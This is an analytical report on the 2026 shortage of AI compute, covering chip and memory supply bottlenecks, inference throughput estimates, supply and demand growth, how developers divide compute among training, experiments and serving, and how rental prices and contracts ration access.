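# Competition for AI compute, and whether efficiency gains relieve or worsen scarcity

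## What AI compute is and what makes it scarce

AI compute is the computing work that artificial intelligence needs. People measure it in arithmetic operations or in hours on the specialised chips that do the work. The stock of those chips is limited at any moment, so when demand exceeds it, some users have to wait or go without. Chatbots, software that writes code, video generators, drug discovery, weather forecasting and research on the next AI models all draw on this stock.

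In March 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that it would end Sora, its app for making short videos from written descriptions. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) described Sora as a heavy user of compute at a time when all the companies building the most capable models were short of it. According to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, OpenAI had by then reportedly moved Sora's chips to a new model, code-named Spud, that runs its coding and business products. The app closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* set 24 September as the end date for the interface that let other companies' software use Sora.

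The need for chips only partly explains why OpenAI shut down Sora. The company's statement, included in CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app*, mentioned growing demand for compute, but the app's audience was also shrinking and it was losing roughly $1 million a day. OpenAI might well have let Sora keep its chips if the app had been popular and profitable. The example matters here because the same chips could be reassigned from making videos to writing code.

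### The chips and the work they do

AI chips, called accelerators, are built to do many simple multiplications and additions at once. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). An AI model is a very large collection of numbers called parameters, and running it means multiplying those numbers with the user's input. An ordinary central processor (CPU) can do the same arithmetic, but far more slowly.

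Training is the computation that produces a model. The software feeds in data, measures how wrong the model's output is, adjusts the parameters slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, can occupy tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Researchers also run many experiments, mostly smaller training runs that test an idea before a full-scale run. Inference, or serving, is the computation that runs the finished model to answer requests. Language models read and write text in chunks called tokens, often a short word or a piece of a longer one. Each token requires some computation, so providers measure use in tokens and commonly bill by the token.

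Lennart Heim, a researcher on compute policy, told Scientific American that if ten times as many people use AI ten times as heavily, the provider needs close to a hundred times the compute for inference. Heim prefers to divide a company's compute into research and serving, and cited reports that research takes about 60 per cent. Demand for serving peaks when people are awake, while training runs day and night. A customer who hits a usage limit at a busy hour may therefore be competing for compute with the company's own experiments as much as with other customers.

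The same accelerator can often serve a hospital, a climate group or a coding agent (a program that writes and tests software over many steps), because all three jobs use the same kind of arithmetic. To switch jobs, the operator loads different parameters. Memory is one limit on what a chip can run. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200 holds 141 gigabytes and its newer B300 holds 288, so the model needs at least four H200s or two B300s, before counting working space.

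Training a large model is more demanding because the chips divide the work and must frequently exchange results before any of them can continue. Slow connections leave expensive hardware idle, so large jobs need a cluster, a group of accelerators linked closely enough to work on one job. An owner can quickly split a cluster of 10,000 chips among a thousand small users, but the same number of chips scattered across a thousand hospitals and universities is a poor substitute for a cluster.

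### From wafer to working server

An accelerator is an assembly of parts, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), from a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, follows the three that matter most:

- Logic dies do the arithmetic. A fabrication plant, or fab, makes them on round slices of silicon called wafers. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced ones.
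- High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips that hold the model's numbers and feed them to the logic fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply it.
- Advanced packaging mounts logic and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. The leading AI chips rely on TSMC's version, known as CoWoS.

A finished accelerator needs all of them, so the scarcest part limits output. A Stanford course page expresses this as a formula in which usable compute grows only as fast as the slowest-growing of chips, memory, energy and networking. Real supply chains are more flexible than that, but the principle is sound. *Which AI Bottleneck Matters Most Right Now?*, by upcurious, estimates that one gigawatt of computing on Nvidia's Rubin generation takes about 55,000 logic wafers and 170,000 memory wafers. With 110,000 logic wafers and 170,000 memory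 wafers, the industry could still build only one gigawatt, and half of the logic wafers would go unused.

Epoch AI estimates that an accelerator's logic is fabricated roughly 16 weeks before shipment and packaged roughly 8 weeks before, with the memory in hand before packaging starts. New factories take years. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output, so one begun in 2026 would reach full output between 2029 and 2031. Relief before then has to come from plants already under way. For the 3-nanometre process, which the next AI chips will use, these are in Tainan in Taiwan (first half of 2027), Arizona (second half of 2027) and Japan (2028). In October TSMC added another in Tainan for the first half of 2028, according to 张 in *台积电法说会*, a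 Chinese account of that month's earnings call. TSMC is also converting older production lines.

More capacity was not built sooner because hardware makers invested cautiously. Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck* reported that five hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, had tripled their capital spending since 2024, to more than $750 billion planned for 2026. The 50 or so largest hardware makers had raised theirs by only half and would spend less than a third as much. They were cautious because an idle fab is ruinously expensive and customers tend to overstate what they need. Wei told analysts in July that every customer was telling the truth about its own demand, but that the claims did not add up to the truth. TSMC therefore checks the progress of its customers' data centres, down to the buildings and racks, to make sure its chips will not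 sit in storage (TSMC, 2026). It still raised its 2026 budget that month, from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion.

Packaging capacity has grown faster. Epoch AI uses estimates of 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 a year later. *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*, from techsoda, cites a projection of 120,000–140,000 by the end of 2026, which would narrow the gap between supply and demand from about 20 per cent to about 10 per cent.

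Memory makers have been slower to expand supply. They stopped building fabs in 2023, when they were losing money, and a new fab takes two to three years to build. Micron expects the first wafers from its Idaho plant in mid-2027 and meaningful shipments from a site in Taiwan in its 2028 financial year. Each AI chip also needs more memory than before (the B300 carries twice as much as the H200), and by the end of 2025 memory made up about two-thirds of an AI chip's component cost.

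Accelerators then go into servers, which also need CPUs, circuit boards and network equipment. Agents have made CPUs scarcer. Morgan Stanley estimates that agent systems use one CPU for every GPU, while chatbot systems use one for every twelve, Hindustan Times reported. Early in 2026, a manager at the chip designer Broadcom said that lasers, which carry data between machines, were also in short supply and that circuit boards were taking longer to deliver, according to Jacobs in *Broadcom sounds the alarm as chip demand is pushing TSMC*.

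The last requirements are a building and electricity. Lead times vary by site, depending on permits, spare capacity in the local grid and whether the neighbours object. By one count, local opposition and lawsuits blocked or delayed $156 billion of American data-centre projects in 2025. Some developers generate their own power instead of relying on the grid, but they may then have to wait for gas turbines. Heim pointed out that turbine makers had seen a decade of flat sales before AI companies asked for several times their output.

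Accounts of the main bottleneck in 2026 varied by source and by month. An analyst on TSMC's April call said that its customers were still naming wafers as the biggest constraint. In May Epoch AI said that packaging had been the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, but that memory had taken over during 2025 and would probably remain the bottleneck through 2027. It considered logic a less severe limit, though likely to tighten. The four largest designers of AI chips had bought over 90 per cent of the world's HBM and advanced packaging in 2025 but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic, so they could still outbid phone makers for wafers. In July Wei said that packaging was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". This seems at odds with projections that the packaging shortfall was narrowing, although a 10 per cent shortfall still leaves orders unfilled.

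An analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis said in the spring that there were too few chips to fill the data centres then under construction. That suggests power and buildings were not the main limit across the industry at the time, even if they held back particular sites.

Evidence that memory is scarce grew stronger in the autumn. Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029 as profit soars* reported in October that the company's memory was effectively sold out for three years, and SK hynix (2026) expected demand to exceed supply through 2030. With an 80 per cent operating margin, the company has a strong incentive to describe the market this way, and its claim that customers want more than twice what it can supply deserves the same discount that Wei applies to his own order book. The buyers' behaviour is more persuasive. Some have switched from stacks of twelve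 memory layers to stacks of eight, according to 董's *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, a Chinese report on the company's call. SK hynix says they are spreading a limited supply over more accelerators, which they probably wouldn't do if memory were easy to get.

### Three meanings of scarcity

When people say that compute is scarce, they may mean one of three things. The first is that the rental price, what one accelerator costs for one hour, is high. The rent of an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, rose by about 30 per cent between November 2025 and April 2026. The second is a shortage at the posted price, when the seller cannot serve everyone willing to pay it and so uses queues, quotas or refusals. GitHub, Microsoft's site for programmers, stopped taking new subscriptions for its coding assistant on 20 April 2026. Heim's impression was that AI companies preferred limiting use to raising prices, and ending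 Sora was also a kind of rationing. The third is that they cannot afford a price that others can.

A hypothetical market shows how these differ. A cloud company owns 100 accelerators. A coding firm wants 80 and will pay up to $6 an hour for each. A video studio wants 20 and will pay up to $4. A hospital wants 20 to read scans but can afford only $2.

| Situation | Hourly price | Chips wanted at that price | Chips available | Who goes without |
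|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low posted price | $2 | 120 | 100 | Whoever is last in the queue |
| Price rises | $3 | 100 | 100 | The hospital |
| A grant lets the hospital pay up to $5 | $4.50 | 100 | 100 | The video studio |
| 20 more chips, and every buyer can pay $6 | $5 | 120 | 120 | Nobody |

At $2, compute is cheap but there is a shortage. At $3, the shortage is gone and a count of unfilled orders would be zero, even though the hospital has no chips. The grant gets the hospital its chips without adding any to the stock, so the studio loses out. In the last row, the price is highest and everyone is served. The rental price is the easiest of these conditions to track from month to month, but it can rise while the queue gets shorter, and it doesn't show who has dropped out.

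Suppose the hospital in the $3 market finds a way to read its scans with 10 chips instead of 20. It can now pay up to $4 a chip on the same budget, so it starts buying again. The more efficient method has made the shortage worse by raising total demand from 100 chips to 110. If the coding firm and the studio also halve their needs, the three buyers together want only 60 chips, and 40 sit idle until someone finds more work for them.

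An efficiency gain delivers the same AI result with less compute, but it may also lead people to run more and larger tasks. Whether it relieves or worsens scarcity depends on which effect is larger.

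## How much output today's chips can produce and how fast demand is growing

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) compares the supply of compute with demand by counting both in tokens. It estimates how many tokens a second the world's newest Nvidia chips could write if they did nothing else. It found that this capacity was growing about 3.4-fold a year while rough measures of demand were growing about tenfold, and concluded that a compute crunch was near if it had not already begun. The demand figures are much less reliable than the supply estimate, which rests on simple arithmetic.

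### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A language model handles a request in two stages. During prefill, it reads the whole prompt at once and stores a set of numbers for each token. These numbers, called the KV cache, let the model refer back to the prompt without processing it again. During decode, the model writes the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

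Different parts of the hardware limit the speed of prefill and decode. In prefill, the chips fetch the model's parameters from memory once and use them on thousands of prompt tokens, so the limit is how fast they can do arithmetic. In decode, they must fetch the parameters again for every new token and do very little arithmetic with them each time, so the limit is memory bandwidth, the rate at which memory can deliver data.

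Chips can calculate and move data at the same time, so Epoch AI treats a job's duration as the longer of its compute time and its data-movement time.

### One rack, step by step

Epoch AI's example uses a GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked Nvidia Blackwell chips. In theory, the rack performs 720 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, and its memory delivers 576 terabytes a second. It serves Kimi K2.6, which in May was the most capable open-weight model on Epoch AI's index. The model has a trillion parameters but uses about 32 billion of them for each token. The example assumes that each of B users sends an 8,000-token prompt and gets a 1,000-token answer.

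- **Prefill, arithmetic.** Each parameter in use costs one multiplication and one addition, which makes 64 billion operations per token and 512 trillion per prompt. That takes about 0.7 milliseconds. Attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the others, brings it to about 1 millisecond per user.
- **Prefill, data.** At half a byte each, the parameters take up 500 gigabytes, and the rack needs 0.9 milliseconds to fetch them. It does this once for all the users together.
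- **Decode, arithmetic.** This adds about 0.5 milliseconds per user for the whole answer.
- **Decode, data.** The rack fetches the 500 gigabytes 1,000 times, which takes 868 milliseconds however many users there are. It also reads each user's KV cache, about 280 megabytes, for every token it writes, which adds 0.5 milliseconds per user.

Operators overlap the stages. While memory is busy with one group's answers, the idle arithmetic units start on the next group's prompts. Adding up the arithmetic and the data movement separately gives the time for one full cycle, in milliseconds:

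cycle time ≈ the larger of 1.5B and 869 + 0.5B

With few users, the fixed 869 milliseconds dominates. Serving 100 people takes hardly longer than serving one, so each extra user is almost free. Here is what the formula gives for different numbers of users:

| Users at once (B) | Arithmetic (ms) | Data movement (ms) | Tokens a second, whole rack | Tokens a second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
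| 100 | 150 | 919 | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 400 | 600 | 1,069 | 374,000 | 935 |
| 869 | 1,304 | 1,304 | 667,000 | 767 |
| 1,738 | 2,607 | 1,738 | 667,000 | 384 |

The two times are equal at B = 869. Beyond that point the arithmetic units are fully busy, so doubling the number of users halves each user's speed and leaves the rack's total output unchanged. Tokens are therefore expensive to make on a lightly used rack, which gives a large provider with steady traffic an advantage over a hospital that runs its own rack.

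Real systems fall short of this because chips wait for one another and software rarely gets the full rated speed out of them. Epoch AI estimated the shortfall by fitting its model to 111 test runs, collected by SemiAnalysis, of an AI model that appears to share K2.6's design. In the best fit, the chips reached 65 per cent of their rated arithmetic speed and 30 per cent of their rated bandwidth, and lost 5 milliseconds on every step.

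After accounting for those losses and adding speculative decoding (a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check), a full 72-chip rack produces about 400,000 tokens a second. This figure is an extrapolation, because the largest tests used far fewer chips. Before the corrections, the theory overestimated the tested speeds fivefold on average, though by less for the fastest systems.

### From one rack to the world

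By the end of 2025 Nvidia had sold about 27,000 of these racks and 21,000 of the faster GB300 version, 3.4 million chips in all. If all of them served Kimi K2.6, and every user got at least 35 tokens a second, they could write:

- 20 billion tokens a second with prompts of 8,000 tokens
- 6 billion with prompts of 25,000
- 500 million with prompts of 128,000

Even the last figure comes to about 150,000 tokens a month for every person on Earth.

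The world's true capacity is larger than these figures, because the chips counted made up only about 40 per cent of its AI compute. But some of those chips had not yet been installed, and many of the rest were training models or running experiments. Leading companies' models are also probably bigger than K2.6. In May, the price per output token of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 7.5 times that of K2.6. If OpenAI kept half of its price as gross margin and Kimi's developer sold roughly at cost, as Epoch AI guesses, a GPT-5.5 token cost nearly four times as much to produce.

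### Why long agent sessions use up capacity

The longest of these prompts is 16 times as long as the shortest and reduces output 40-fold. If a 1,000-token answer takes 2.5 milliseconds of a rack's time with the shortest prompt, it takes about 100 milliseconds with the longest.

Attention accounts for much of the increase. Because attention compares tokens with one another, its compute grows with the square of the prompt's length, while the rest of the compute grows in proportion to the length. Attention takes about 0.3 milliseconds of the 1 millisecond of prefill in the example. With a prompt 16 times as long, attention takes 256 times as long, or nearly 80 milliseconds, while the rest grows from 0.7 to 11 milliseconds. Decode also gets slower, because the KV cache grows to about 4.5 gigabytes per user and the rack has to read all of it for each token it generates.

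Coding agents routinely produce long prompts because at every step an agent gives the model its instructions, the files it has opened and the results of what it has tried so far. The average request on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers reach many models, has about 6,000 tokens of input. Agentic coding requests average around 25,000, and long sessions reach several hundred thousand. Programming also grew from 11 per cent to about half of queries during 2025, according to OpenRouter figures that IT-Online reported.

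The 500 million figure is probably too pessimistic for agents. Epoch AI assumed that each request is a single exchange in which the model processes the whole prompt from scratch, but a provider can keep the KV cache between steps and process only the new tokens. This avoids most of the prefill but uses memory. A 262,000-token session would take up about 9 gigabytes on K2.6, so a GB200 rack can hold roughly 1,400 such sessions after loading the model. SemiAnalysis explains that long conversations fill the fast memory, and operators then have to move caches to ordinary memory or solid-state drives and back. A waiting agent can therefore occupy scarce memory while the arithmetic units are idle.

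### Setting supply against demand

Capacity growth depends on the combined arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth of all chips. In May, arithmetic speed was rising 3.4-fold a year and memory bandwidth 4.1-fold. The slower of the two eventually sets the limit, and in Epoch AI's projection, capacity grew about 3.4-fold a year at every prompt length. A longer Epoch AI series shows total computing capacity growing about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

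There is no comparable record of demand, so Epoch AI used proxies. Google had reported serving 1.2 billion tokens a second across all its products. Exponential View, a research newsletter, estimated that all providers together served 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. Both counts had grown roughly tenfold in a year.

The level of use is a different matter. Both totals appear to include the tokens that models read as well as those they write, and the capacity figures count only the written ones. Converting the worldwide total to output, with the same mix of input and output that each capacity estimate assumes, gives a surprising result:

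| Tokens in and out per request | Capacity (output tokens a second) | Use (output tokens a second) | Use as a share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 560 million | 3% |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 190 million | 3% |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 39 million | 8% |

On these numbers, the world was using a small fraction of what its Blackwell chips could produce. If the gap shrank by a factor of about 2.9 a year, as the two growth figures imply, it would close in two to three years. Yet customers were already hitting usage limits that spring, so some of the apparent spare capacity must have gone to research, larger models and reserves that providers keep for busy hours. On this comparison, the case for a crunch depends on growth in use rather than its current level.

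Epoch AI also estimated demand by extrapolating from heavy users. Some Apple engineers could reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens, enough for about 25 million output tokens at Kimi's prices. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, including about 1 million output tokens per employee per day. There are roughly 30 million software engineers in the world, and about 47 per cent of developers in one survey used AI daily. If that share of engineers used tokens at the Meta average or the Apple limit, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second.

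This range describes possible demand, and its top figure assumes that everyone reaches a spending limit. The demand figures also assume prompts of 25,000 tokens. At that length, the chips could write 6 billion tokens a second, enough to meet even the highest figure. Epoch AI says the chips would struggle to meet all of this demand with prompts of 128,000 tokens. That is true of the top of the range, but with prompts that long, Meta's 60 trillion tokens would contain only a fifth as much output.

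### Does ten times the tokens mean ten times the compute?

If the average token took as much compute this year as last, a tenfold increase in tokens would outrun supply, which grows 3.4-fold at a fixed model size. The balance therefore depends on how the average model changes. If the compute behind an average token fell by about two-thirds in a year, ten times the tokens would need only about 3.4 times the compute, and supply would just keep up.

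A fall of that size is possible. The price of a given level of performance on a test of graduate-level science questions has been dropping about 13-fold a year, according to Epoch AI research covered in Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*. Some of that drop comes from smaller models taking over work that once needed large ones. Summarizing search results, for example, doesn't need a trillion parameters. But users also move to newer and larger models, and their prompts get longer. We can't tell from the token counts which effect is larger.

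Falling prices presumably also caused part of the growth in tokens, so demand at a constant price must have grown less than the raw token counts. OpenAI's GPT-4o cost a quarter to a sixth as much as GPT-4 when it came out, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost half as much as Claude 2. Epoch AI acknowledges all of these problems and still thinks demand is probably growing faster than supply. The rise in H100 rents between November 2025 and April 2026 supports that view for those months without relying on token counts.

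### What changed after May

Epoch AI reported in October that the total computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. It also found signs of a further slowdown, but these were not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total stock of computing power will eventually grow at that rate too. Three years of growth at that rate would multiply the stock by about 16, compared with about 39 at 3.4-fold a year.

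For agents, however, supply has grown faster than the May estimate implied. Arithmetic speed poorly predicts how many agents a chip can serve, so in November Epoch AI introduced an index that also accounts for memory, the links between chips and low-precision arithmetic. The index models an agent with 262,000 tokens already in its cache and about 1,000 new ones to process. By this measure, the world's capacity for agents rose 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while plain computing capacity rose 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian account of the study, gives a 90 per cent range of 4.2 to 5.1 for the 4.6-fold estimate.

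Blackwell chips account for most of the difference. By mid-2026 they supplied half of the world's raw computing power and about 73 per cent of its capacity for agents. The index gives one GB300 eight times the capacity for agents of an H200. Nvidia's own comparisons favour the new chips even more. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives Nvidia's figures for a test in which a GB300 kept 57.5 coding agents running at once and an H200 only 1.4, a ratio of 41. When Epoch AI checked its index against Kimi K3, a newer model, the GB300 delivered only about half of the predicted throughput.

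The 4.6-fold rise probably won't repeat. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, and Epoch AI expects a gain of about 2.2 times from GB300 to Rubin, rather than eight. A reasonable estimate is that supply for agents grows three- to fivefold a year, well short of tenfold.

Evidence about demand since May is patchier, and some of it points to faster growth. Amazon's cloud division served more tokens in the first quarter of 2026 than in its whole previous history, according to Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026). If growth was steady, use must have more than doubled each quarter, which is over 16-fold a year. OpenAI's researchers are an extreme case. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October, up 62 per cent in a month.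 For the top tenth the figure was at least $23,000, and it had doubled. These researchers don't pay for the AI they use, and no group's use can keep growing at that pace for long. Still, the median is eight times the Apple limit that Epoch AI used in May for its upper estimate.

Anthropic's accounts are the best evidence against a simple tenfold growth figure. Its filing to sell shares to the public, analysed in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, shows that revenue rose 14-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while spending on serving customers rose only 2.3-fold, from $1.02 billion to $2.38 billion. Use can evidently grow much faster than the compute behind it. But the filing also states that customers wanted more compute than Anthropic could supply, so the 2.3-fold rise reflects what the company could spare for them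 and excludes unmet demand.

### How compute divides among training, experiments and serving

The final training run that produces a named model uses only part of a developer's compute, because developers also run experiments, generate training data and train models that they never release. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much of developers' research and development spending on compute went to final runs. They drew on a previous estimate for OpenAI and the stock-market filings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

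Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) uses reported figures for OpenAI to show the wider split between research and serving. For Anthropic, Epoch AI used press reports of the company's 2025 finances. The last row below comes from Anthropic's filing.

| Company and period | Serving users | Research and development | Final training runs, as a share of R&D |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Under half | Over half | 9.6% |
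| MiniMax, late 2024 to September 2025 | – | – | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | – | – | 12.3% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half | – |
| Anthropic, 2025 | About 40% | About 60% | – |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At most 27%, plus up to 7% for free users | At least 66%, including internal use | – |

These figures are clearly shares of spending, not of arithmetic performed, except for OpenAI's 2025 split, where the measure is less clear. Experiments keep chips less busy than final runs do, so their share of the arithmetic is somewhat lower than their share of spending. If final runs took a tenth of OpenAI's research spending in 2025, as they did in 2024, then they used only about 5 per cent of its compute, while experiments and related work used about 45 per cent and serving used the other half.

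These proportions don't apply to the whole world. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta) used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Later median estimates for the five add up to the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s. The world then had the equivalent of about 16 million in operation if chips take three months to go from sale to use, or 12 million if they take six. The remaining chips were used to choose posts and advertisements for social networks, run open-weight models, generate images or serve many kinds of cloud customers.

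It is also unclear which chips to attribute to each company. Cloud providers such as Microsoft run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and counting or excluding the chips used for this changes the estimates by 10 to 25 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

The most quoted global figures come from the consultancy Deloitte. According to AlgeriaTech, Deloitte put inference at a third of AI compute in 2023 and half in 2025, and projected two-thirds for 2026. Some later articles repeat that projection as a measurement. It is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's accounts, in which paying customers' share of compute fell from at most 44 per cent in the first half of 2025 to at most 27 per cent a year later.

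Part of the conflict is over definitions. When a researcher's coding agent runs a finished model, the chips are doing inference, but the company records the cost as research. Generating training data with a model is also technically inference. Deloitte's two-thirds could therefore be roughly right as the share of chip use that is inference, but far too high as the share that serves customers.

As a rough check, if the five big developers hold 38 per cent of the world's compute and use a little under half of it for serving, everyone else would have to use about 80 per cent of their chips for serving to bring the worldwide share to two-thirds. Advertising systems might well reach that level, but CoreWeave, a large neocloud, has said only that more than half of its fleet serves inference.

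In 2026, serving probably takes between half and two-thirds of the world's AI compute, final training runs take between 3 and 11 per cent, and experiments, data generation and internal use take most of the remainder. Nobody has measured the total, and the serving share could plausibly be below half. Compute is moving towards the companies that do the most research. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November finding that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, and Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter.

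## How prices, contracts and usage limits decide who gets compute

Long-term private contracts cover most of the market for rented accelerators, so large customers have usually claimed the chips before anyone can rent them by the hour. Owners offer the rest on a spot market, where prices change daily. AI companies use their own or rented chips to sell subscriptions and tokens, and when demand is too high, they often limit use instead of raising prices. Startups without credit lose out in the contract market, laboratories with fixed budgets lose out in the spot market, and heavy users on flat monthly fees run into usage limits.

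### Contracts and prepayment

Many of the smaller neoclouds borrow money to buy chips and pledge the chips as collateral. They need rental income for the life of the loan, so a three-year contract with a reliable customer can be worth more to them than a higher price from someone who may leave next month.

Scarcity let sellers insist on tougher terms. In late 2025, CoreWeave raised its prices by more than 20 per cent and its minimum term for smaller customers from one year to three, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*, a Wall Street Journal story from April 2026. By October, cloud providers were often asking startups for as much as 30 per cent of a multi-year contract upfront, and some also wanted a guarantor who would pay if the startup couldn't, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending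 Silicon Valley*. Earlier in the boom, a startup could rent a cluster from Amazon without a long commitment or a huge deposit.

Contract length and deposits can matter more than the hourly price. In 2025, a startup backed by the investor Y Combinator needed 120 GPUs for a two-month training run and couldn't find a suitable contract. At an assumed rent of $3 per GPU per hour, the run would have cost about $526,000. A three-year contract for the same GPUs would cost $9.5 million, with a 30 per cent deposit of $2.8 million, more than five times the cost of the run. The startup could sublet the GPUs for the other 34 months, but it would then be running a rental business and would lose money if rents fell.

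A university laboratory with a one-year grant may be able to match anyone's hourly price this year, but it can't promise payments for a second and third year because no funder has approved them.

Investors have started to secure compute for the companies they back. Y Combinator opened a cluster for its startups in July, and other venture-capital firms reserve chips and rent them to their companies, or guarantee the companies' contracts. At Radical Ventures, a team led by David Katz checks with suppliers that capacity will be available before the firm decides to invest. These arrangements help startups with well-connected backers, but not hospitals or climate research groups.

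A company with a signed contract doesn't always get its chips. Arcee, a startup that builds open-weight models, had secured commitments for money and compute from one partner, but the deal collapsed when the partner's data centre was delayed. Some companies protect themselves by signing for more capacity than they need, which makes the shortage worse for everyone else. Noah Shinn, who runs the AI assistant company Instinct, has wondered publicly whether to buy enough compute now for 100 million users, though the leases could bankrupt the company if those users don't come.

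The largest buyers get better terms. In May, Anthropic agreed to lease more than 300 megawatts of computing capacity from SpaceX, which had acquired Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February. Sen reported in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that by November, Anthropic had committed up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX through 2029. Its payments will reach $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. Yet from early 2027 Anthropic can leave on 90 days' notice, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome, while a small CoreWeave customer has to commit for three years. SpaceX and CoreWeave have different businesses, and SpaceX can also end the agreement, but few startups could negotiate such an exit.

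### The spot market

Spot customers pay by the hour without a long commitment. On-demand rentals last as long as the customer wants, while interruptible rentals cost less because the owner can take the chips back.

Spot prices move quickly because compute can't be stored. *AI Token Futures Market* (Xing, 2026) compares tokens to electricity for this reason, and the comparison works for chip-hours too. An unrented hour is lost, so an owner with idle chips gains from renting them at any price above the cost of running them. When every chip is busy, buyers bid against each other because there is no stockpile to draw on.

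Buyers bid prices up for most of 2026. *What Nvidia's CFO Just Revealed About GPU Demand Should Have Every AI Investor Paying Attention* (Duprey, 2026) reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told investors in May that rents had risen even for the H100 and the much older A100. Nvidia profits from that impression, but figures from Ornn, a New York company that tracks rental prices, also show rents rising. In late October, the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published Ornn's figures for price changes since January, and Asianet Newsable reported them.

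| Period | Chip | Type of rental and origin of the figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | All | CoreWeave's own prices | up more than 20% |
| Two months to early April 2026 | Blackwell | Spot, Ornn | $2.75 to $4.08 an hour (up 48%) |
| January to May 2026 | H100 | Type not stated, Nvidia | up 20% |
| January to May 2026 | A100 | Type not stated, Nvidia | up 15% |
| January to late October 2026 | H200 | Spot, Ornn | up 160% |
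| January to late October 2026 | B200 (Blackwell) | Spot, Ornn | up 120% |
| January to late October 2026 | H100 | Spot, Ornn | up 35% |
| Year to October 2026 | H100 | One-year contract, SemiAnalysis | up 60% |

Andreessen Horowitz found that rents for every GPU model it tracked were 9 to 143 per cent higher than they would be if GPUs lost a sixth of their value each year, as accountants often assume.

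The gap between the H200 and the H100 is striking because the two chips do arithmetic at the same speed. But the H200 has more and faster memory, which long agent sessions need. The growth of coding agents therefore probably explains much of the gap, although Ornn's figures aren't enough to confirm this.

These increases are hard on anyone with a fixed budget. On the spot market, a laboratory could buy only 38 per cent as many H200 hours in late October as it could for the same money in January. For H100s, the figure was 74 per cent. A company whose revenue grows with its use of compute can pass on some of the cost, but a research grant stays the same size.

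Startups that can't pay the going rate also turn to weaker suppliers. San Francisco Compute, which inspects data centres and rents out their capacity, found one promising site in what looked like a converted chicken coop. Some startups have signed with providers that lack proper security, a risk that a hospital with patient records can hardly take.

### Why the price indices disagree

In mid-October, renting an H100 cost $2.74 an hour by one measure and $3.53 by another. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) explained that the lower figure came from completed rentals at neoclouds and gave more weight to large deals. The higher figure was the median of 36 advertised on-demand rates from 34 providers. An advertised rate counts even if nobody pays it, and big customers usually negotiate discounts.

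Whether H100 rents appear to be rising or falling also depends on the time window. The index of completed rentals had fallen 1.8 per cent in a week but was still 4.6 per cent higher than 30 days before.

Contract length also makes prices confusing. SemiAnalysis separates on-demand rentals from commitments of several months or years, because a three-year commitment is a different product from a rental the customer can end tomorrow. When prices are expected to fall, a long contract should be cheaper per hour than a short one. A sudden shortage can raise the spot price while the contract price barely moves. Prices in existing contracts generally don't change, so many companies still pay last year's rates.

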